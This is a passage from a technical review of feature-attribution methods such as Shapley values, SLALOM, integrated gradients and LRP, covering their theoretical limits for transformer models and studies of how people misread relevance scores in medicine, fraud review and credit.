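Whenever x₁ is 1 the output is 1, so x₁ alone guarantees the prediction and x₂ is irrelevant. The value function averages the output over the missing features, with all their values equally likely. It gives 0.75 when both are missing, 1 when only x₁ is known, 1.25 when only x₂ is known, and 1 when both are known. The Shapley values are

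φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

The irrelevant feature gets all the credit and the relevant one gets none.

The values are exact, so sampling error can't explain this result. The problem also isn't limited to functions with two features or a numerical output. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree with four binary features that outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. For an input of four zeros, the output is 0. The last three zeros guarantee this output whatever the first feature is, so the first feature is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.17 while the others get −0.12 each.

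*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the same idea in a proof for any number of features from four upward. One feature acts as a switch, like the first feature in the decision tree. When it is off, the output is 0, and when it is on, the remaining features determine the output. Those features produce a 0 at the input and a 1 at every point that differs from it in exactly one of them. Turning the switch on therefore raises a coalition's average output, unless the coalition already contains all the other features. The switch contributes positively to almost every coalition, whereas the contributions of the other features have mixed signs and partly cancel.

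Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 99.67% of the functions, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a nonzero score, and in 61.72% an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. An irrelevant feature can have the largest score in functions of any size, but here it did so in only 1.90% of the functions and in just 1,664 of more than a million combinations of function and input. Trained language models may look nothing like these functions.

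### Guarantees and average effects

Logical relevance and average effect are different quantities, so Marques-Silva and Huang go too far when they conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. In the decision tree, learning that the switch is open doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. A positive score correctly reflects this increase, even though the switch makes no difference once the other features are known.

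Additive scores and logical relevance disagree even in a linear model, where there is little doubt about the right scores. Suppose a review contains "superb", "dull" and "slow", which add +5, −3 and −3 to the logit, and a missing word adds nothing. The logit is −1, so the model predicts an unfavourable review. "Dull" and "slow" together guarantee that prediction whether or not "superb" is present, but neither word guarantees it alone. "Superb" is therefore logically irrelevant, yet it has the largest effect of any word and nearly reversed the decision. Giving it a score of zero would poorly serve a user who wanted to know how the model arrived at −1.

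The critics have a point about how people have advertised Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early paper by Strumbelj and Kononenko, which promised a contribution of 0 for a feature with "no influence on the prediction". The null player axiom guarantees a 0 only for features that never change any coalition's value. An applicant who reads a feature's high score as the reason for a rejection may change that feature and still be rejected.

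*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) softens the earlier verdict by attributing the problem entirely to the value function and keeping the Shapley formula. Its alternative value functions depend on whether the prediction stays the same, rather than on the average output. In the strictest version, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a value function of this kind and links it to logical relevance. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero, because removing it from a sufficient set leaves the set sufficient.

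The repaired scores are 1 and 0 in the two-feature example, and 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 in the decision tree. In the three-token classifier, every reduced text that contains "not" has a negative logit, so "not" guarantees the unfavourable class by itself. It scores 1, and "good" and "film" score 0. These scores correctly identify which words guarantee the class, but they no longer show that "good" counts in the film's favour.

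For a language model, the repair is also hard to compute. If any word may fill each position outside a set of fixed words, checking that the set is sufficient means ruling out a counterexample among an enormous number of texts. Fixing only a few words will rarely guarantee the model's output across all of them. Létoffé and colleagues also describe explanations based on a sample of the model's behaviour, which are more practical but guarantee less.

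### Why a transformer is not an additive model

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, ask whether a transformer could ever behave like the sum that additive scores suggest. In an additive model, every token has a weight w, and the log odds of a class are

F(t₁, …, tₙ) = b + w(t₁) + … + w(tₙ)

for every text, where b is a constant. They prove that a transformer can't represent such a model unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

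The proof uses a text that repeats one word. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, an additive model's output rises by 1.5 with each repetition. In a transformer, all the copies have the same value vector and the attention weights sum to 1, so attention returns the same vector for one copy as for ten. The rest of the layer therefore produces the same output, and the same argument applies to each later layer. In the three-token classifier, "good" and "good good" both score 2.

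The proof leaves out position embeddings, which would let a model distinguish copies of a repeated word. A special token at the start of the text also breaks the exact argument, because the token's share of the attention shrinks as the word repeats. Leemann and colleagues reply that a network of reasonable size would still have difficulty undoing the softmax for every possible text.

They tested this on unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models, trained on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule over ten words. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule approximately. The transformers gave almost the same output however often the word "perfect" occurred, and extra layers didn't help. When KernelSHAP explained BERT and GPT-2, it scored "perfect" above its true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones, as expected if a nearly constant output is divided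 among more copies of the word.

A scientist could not have recovered the additive rule from SHAP's scores. The scores may still have been right about these models, which hadn't learned the rule.

The theorem also concerns all texts at once, while SHAP explains one text and its reduced versions. A transformer's output can be exactly additive across those versions. In the three-token classifier, it is additive when a placeholder with a value of 0 keeps each removed word's attention, but not when that attention goes to the other words. The error in describing a transformer with a single weight per word therefore depends on how removing words changes the attention.

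### A value and an importance for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, which gives each token two numbers. The value v is the output the token would produce alone. The importance s determines how much it counts beside other tokens:

F(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

Adding the same amount to every importance changes nothing, so SLALOM fixes their sum in advance.

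The three-token classifier has exactly this form, so five runs are enough to describe it. Its outputs for the single words give the values, which are −8 for "not", 2 for "good" and 0 for "film". The output for "not good" is −4, so "not" gets 0.6 of the weight and counts 1.5 times as much as "good". The output for "not film" is −3, so "not" gets 0.375 of the weight and counts 0.6 times as much as "film". These numbers correctly predict 0.57 for "good film" and −2 for the full text without running the classifier on either. They also show that "film" dilutes the output because it has a value of 0 and a high importance.

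In general, the minimum is 2m − 1 runs for m different tokens. Leemann and colleagues found this procedure numerically unstable on real models, so they fit SLALOM to many samples instead. They use either random pairs of tokens, which is fast, or copies of the text with some tokens removed, which is more accurate.

SLALOM's accurate version predicted the effect of removing up to ten tokens with as much as 70% less squared error than the next best method, LRP. The test suits this version because it learns from similar removals, while LRP doesn't, and Leemann and colleagues had to treat LRP's scores as a linear model to include it in the test. With 5,000 samples, the accurate version took 3.8 seconds per text and SHAP took 11.6, but LRP took 0.02 seconds.

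Having two numbers for each token, a value and an importance, helps less when the user needs a ranking. To rank tokens, Leemann and colleagues multiply each token's value by the exponential of its importance, which gives "film" a score of zero again. In a test that used only the ranking, these combined scores did as well as SHAP's on average.

SLALOM's output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so it can't explain a model that scores "not" and "bad" negatively but "not bad" positively. The formula also doesn't account for word order. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the meaning of phrases, and recommend it only for models with attention-like nonlinear parts.

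### What Shapley values do guarantee

Chen and Guo defend Shapley values by starting from what a financial analyst would expect of an explanation. They prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline meet these expectations:

- If a word gives a higher output than its baseline in every context, its score is not negative.
- If "strong" gives a higher output than "stable" in every context, it scores at least as high in the same sentence.
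- If one word in a sentence always has a larger effect than another, it scores at least as high.
- If a word always has a larger effect in one model than in another, its score in the first model is at least as high.

They also prove that scores preserve diminishing effects, where each step up in tone adds less than the one before. The proofs follow from the formula, since an average of positive contributions must be positive.

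In one example, a general text classifier assigns a probability of 0.56 to technology for the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace". The probability is 0.24 without "AI" and "lending", 0.82 with only "AI", and 0.05 with only "lending". Adding "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so its Shapley value is about 0.55. Adding "lending" lowers the probability with or without "AI", and its Shapley value is about −0.22.

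These guarantees are useful and don't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, who consider whether a model's behaviour can be inferred from the score. Chen and Guo start from a known behaviour and show that the score must agree with it. Users usually have only the score and want to infer the behaviour, which these guarantees don't justify. In the three-token classifier, for example, "film" has a positive Shapley value, but adding it to "good" lowers the output.

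Chen and Guo sometimes make this reverse inference. For a statement about Tesla, "gross margin" scored 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, and they conclude from the third property that "gross margin" matters more. The property would support this only if they had first checked that "gross margin" has the larger effect in every context.

Replacing one word can also shift the scores of the unchanged words. When "stable" replaced "strong" in a sentence about earnings, the score of "earnings" rose from 0.05 to 0.34. The guarantees also don't cover comparisons in which both the word and the model differ. Chen and Guo show that Shapley values can't establish whether gross margin matters more for Amazon than earnings do for Tesla.

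They exclude integrated gradients because it requires continuous inputs, and turning words into embeddings may not preserve an order such as "weak" to "strong".

### Scores taken from inside the model

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to integrated gradients because the method is complete and linear, even though it uses the model's gradients. Steerling-8B's token scores use the same method, so the theorem applies to them too.

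The theorem doesn't apply to LRP when LRP leaves part of the output unassigned to features. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, LRP equals gradient times input. For model B in the earlier table, it gives the feature −1 and the biases +2, so the feature's score has the correct sign for a small change. A complete method must give the feature the whole difference of 1. In a transformer, however, LRP also treats normalization and sometimes attention as fixed, so its scores may not match the true local effect.

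Steerling's concept contributions avoid the problem because the step from concepts to logit is linear. However, they exactly predict only the effects of changes at the concept layer, not the effects of changes to the text.

Internal scores can also conflict with logical relevance. If the attention products for "superb", "dull" and "slow" are +5, −3 and −3, LRP with fixed attention also ranks "superb" first, even though it is irrelevant. The proofs about averages over coalitions don't apply to LRP, but any method that divides up the logit measures something other than which words guarantee the class.

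Non-additivity limits how internal scores can be used more than it undermines their correctness. In the three-token classifier, the products of attention weight and value add up exactly to the output, but they don't predict how the output changes when a word is removed and the attention shifts. A model's internals can supply the missing information, since a one-layer model contains both numbers that SLALOM has to estimate from outside.

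*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) establishes a limit on feature rankings from any source, and its core proof has been checked in the proof language Lean. The limit applies when features are strongly correlated and equally good models can rank them differently. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together, and one training run produces a model that relies on "Hong" while another produces one that relies on "Kong". A single ranking for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two words unordered. A developer who retrains a model should therefore recompute its scores, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

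## How people are misled by relevance scores

Even an exact score can leave its reader with a false belief, because people often take a score to mean something it doesn't measure.

### Common misreadings

One mistake is to assume that a word with a high relevance score names a cause of the predicted outcome. A model that predicts diabetes from hospital records may rely on the word "insulin", so SHAP gives it a high score, and a map of attention weights may highlight it too. But patients take insulin because they have diabetes. A model can predict from consequences as easily as from causes, and neither method distinguishes the two.

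*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* uses the word "determinants" for features that SHAP ranked as important to a model, including eating frequency and snacking. The word can easily lead readers to think that snacking less would bring remission. The ranking alone is no evidence of this, and the paper warns that its rankings are specific to the model and are not firm evidence of a biological hierarchy.

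Readers may also mistake a score for the effect of deleting a word. In the three-token classifier, "not" has a Shapley value of −5.02, but deleting it from "not good film" raises the output by only 2.57. The two numbers differ because the Shapley value also averages over texts in which other words are missing. Attention weights are even less reliable for predicting the effect of a deletion. "Film" has half of the attention, so readers might think the unfavourable rating depends on it, but deleting it makes the rating worse.

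A score that matches intuition can persuade readers that the model reasons as they do. For example, a classifier that gives "not" alone −8 and "not good" only −4 treats "not" as a strongly negative word, much like "awful". If "bad" also had a negative value, the classifier would rate "not bad film" unfavourably. But someone who sees a large negative score for "not" in "not good film" will probably conclude that the classifier understands negation. An attention map that highlighted "not" and "good" could give the same false impression.

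*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of professionals who treat heart disease, found strong support for SHAP. Many participants felt its explanations matched their clinical experience, and one would have guessed the same top blood marker. This suggests the model uses a sensible feature, but not that it uses the feature as a doctor would. Another participant admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was.

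### How people read highlighted words

Many explanations colour each word according to its score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read these colours correctly. They showed 50 people 150 short review sentences with words in randomly assigned shades of red, and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important a particular word was to the model.

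The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Participants gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to words with a strong positive or negative meaning. They therefore seem to have mixed their own opinions with what the colours showed. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why it would matter. A reader like this could dismiss a correct highlight on a planted token such as "#1".

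Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with German sentences and with real integrated gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings each time. Showing the scores as bars instead of colours removed this effect.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, found that the colour of a word's neighbours changes how important the word itself looks, and that left and right neighbours have different effects. They question whether explanations should continue to show scores word by word.

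### What people understand from a SHAP chart

People can't tell what relevance scores mean just from seeing them as bars on a chart. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, using QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They showed SHAP charts and leave-one-out scores to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Some participants saw the leave-one-out scores as a chart, and others saw them as text.

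Most participants could find the feature with the highest score. They then had to choose the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The odds in the study correspond to these success rates:

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 39% |

Only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only with leave-one-out. Yet participants rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at 5.6 (public) and 6.2 (students) out of 10. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too hard, but the descriptions were only a sentence long.

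One of the wrong descriptions was that each percentage was the portion of the risk associated with that feature. An example from the study shows why this can't be true of leave-one-out scores. QCancer calculated a risk of 31.9% for a fictitious 65-year-old smoker. According to the explanation, difficulty swallowing raised the risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while body mass index lowered it by 2.2. These numbers add up to 108 points, over three times the whole risk, although each correctly gives the effect of changing one feature. SHAP scores do add up to the difference between the patient's risk and a baseline patient's, but they don't give the effect of changing one feature.

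The format of an explanation affected how well people thought they understood it. Members of the public rated their understanding of leave-one-out, a simpler method than SHAP, at 6.6 when they read the explanation as text. They rated it at 5.5 when they saw a chart, about the same as for SHAP charts, so the simpler method seemed clearer only when it was explained in words.

People can also like explanations without understanding them. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed SHAP explanations of their schedules, and nurses who used the explanations more tended to be more satisfied (correlation 0.46). The study did not test whether the nurses interpreted the scores correctly.

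### Trust, confidence and accuracy

An explanation might still be useful if it helped people recognize when a model was wrong. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people and a network that identifies birds in photographs. Five groups saw heat maps of the important image regions, three saw explanations based on concepts or on contrasts between images, and one saw only the predictions. Participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly.

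The heat maps brought no significant improvement over seeing only the predictions, whereas some of the other explanations did better. Akula and Zhu don't give the size of these differences. Participants rated the heat maps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, and the other explanations between 6.1 and 7.4.

Despite the paper's title, the network had no attention weights. The heat maps came from methods such as LIME and LRP, so the result is evidence against image heat maps in general. With about 20 people per group, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

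Another trial tested Shapley values on tabular data. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Reviewers saw a model's risk score, either alone or with a chart of Shapley values and reasons derived from them. The charts used eight value functions.

None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, but three increased the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%. For example, a 58% increase in the odds would raise the share of ratings at or above a given confidence level from 50% to 61%. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss.

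Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. The reviewers' extra confidence was unjustified, but the trial doesn't show that it led to worse decisions. Standard measures of explanation quality, including a deletion test of faithfulness, also didn't predict which explanations people found clear.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong AI advice affects people's judgments. They asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish photographs of melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI that was right on ten of them. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

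| What people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map added | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation added | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heat map made little difference and did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. The explanation written by a language model helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The overall gains therefore depend on the AI's accuracy. If people followed a less accurate AI just as readily, it would do more harm than good once it was right less than about 62% of the time.

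Wrong AI advice had little effect on 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin disease. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and medical students did rely more on the AI in the same task. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

In simulated cases, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) found that physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look more at the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. This also gives little reason to expect explanations to expose bad advice.

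### Explanations that helped

In the dermatology study, written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. In a trial with radiology cases, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that physicians' diagnoses were 7.2% more accurate when a language model gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave only its answer.

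Highlights can also save time. *HoT* (2025) has a language model mark the facts in a question that its answer refers to. With these highlights, people took 47 seconds on average to check an answer, nearly 25% less than without them. They correctly accepted 84% of the right answers but caught only 55% of the wrong ones.

None of these explanations is a relevance score. A physician can compare a written reason with the scan, and a reader can compare a highlighted fact with the question. But a relevance score describes the model's computation, and nobody can check that description just by reading the text.

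### Labels that nobody can read

Correct relevance scores can be displayed incorrectly. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) examined SHAP and LIME plots for languages written from right to left. The plots could show the letters in reverse order and, in Arabic-based scripts, fail to join them. This didn't affect the scores, but readers couldn't tell which words the scores belonged to.

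The fault was in Matplotlib, which draws the plots. Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language, had a text-recognition program read them back, and calculated the character error rate, which is the number of letters to insert, delete or replace to recover the original word, divided by the word's length. They also tested a common workaround that rearranges the letters before plotting.

| Language | Older version | Older version with workaround | Version 3.11.0 | Version 3.11.0 with workaround |
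|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixed the problem. But it reverses text that the workaround has already rearranged, so a program that used to draw readable labels can now draw unreadable ones without an error message. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu are mostly due to the limits of the recognition program. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't measure how often people misunderstood the plots.

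Language models add another difficulty because their tokens are often pieces of words. Zia and Malik point out that a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no valid form on its own, so these plots need scores for whole words.

### Explanations in credit and medicine

A developer can make a biased model look harmless under SHAP and LIME, so low scores for sensitive features don't prove that a model is fair. This can mislead people who make or review credit and health decisions, because they may treat relevance scores as evidence that a model is acceptable.

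In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about an automated credit assessment in Austria. It held that people can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data. A complex formula is not enough, but the court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be. SHAP scores don't show this. Leave-one-out comes closer if the baseline is a realistic alternative, such as a slightly higher income.

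US lenders must give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. SHAP can help identify them, but the reasons may depend on the baseline. Income could rank first when the baseline is the average applicant, and existing debt could rank first when it is someone who only just qualified.

The US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on clinical decision-support software in January 2026. Some of this software can avoid regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The agency recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. A SHAP chart covers the logic for only one patient at a time, and it doesn't cover the data or the validation.

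### Checks a reader can make

The simplest check is to remove the highest-scoring token and run the model again. In the three-token classifier, this shows that "film", the top token by attention weight, was not a reason for the unfavourable rating. Removing a low-scoring token as well gives a useful comparison. If removing the top token changes nothing, another word may provide the same information, as with "awful" and "dreadful", so it helps to remove both before rejecting the explanation.

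Recalculating the scores with a different baseline shows which conclusions depend on the baseline. For text, the reader could delete tokens in one calculation and replace them with a mask symbol or a realistic alternative in the other. In the three-token classifier, only the finding that "not" has the lowest score would hold in both calculations.

Comparing two methods is most informative when they work differently. GradientSHAP and integrated gradients use similar calculations, so their agreement adds little. Leave-one-out differs more from fixed-attention LRP. It gives "film" a score of +2, while fixed-attention LRP gives it 0, which suggests that the word affects the output by drawing attention away from other words. As the tests of faithfulness showed, comparing two methods doesn't establish which of them, if either, is right, whether or not they agree.

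To check whether a model reasons as a person would, the reader can try a text on which a simpler rule would give a different answer. Running the classifier on "not" alone shows that it doesn't handle negation as a person would. Only evidence from outside the model, such as a clinical trial, can show that a feature causes a real-world outcome like remission from diabetes.
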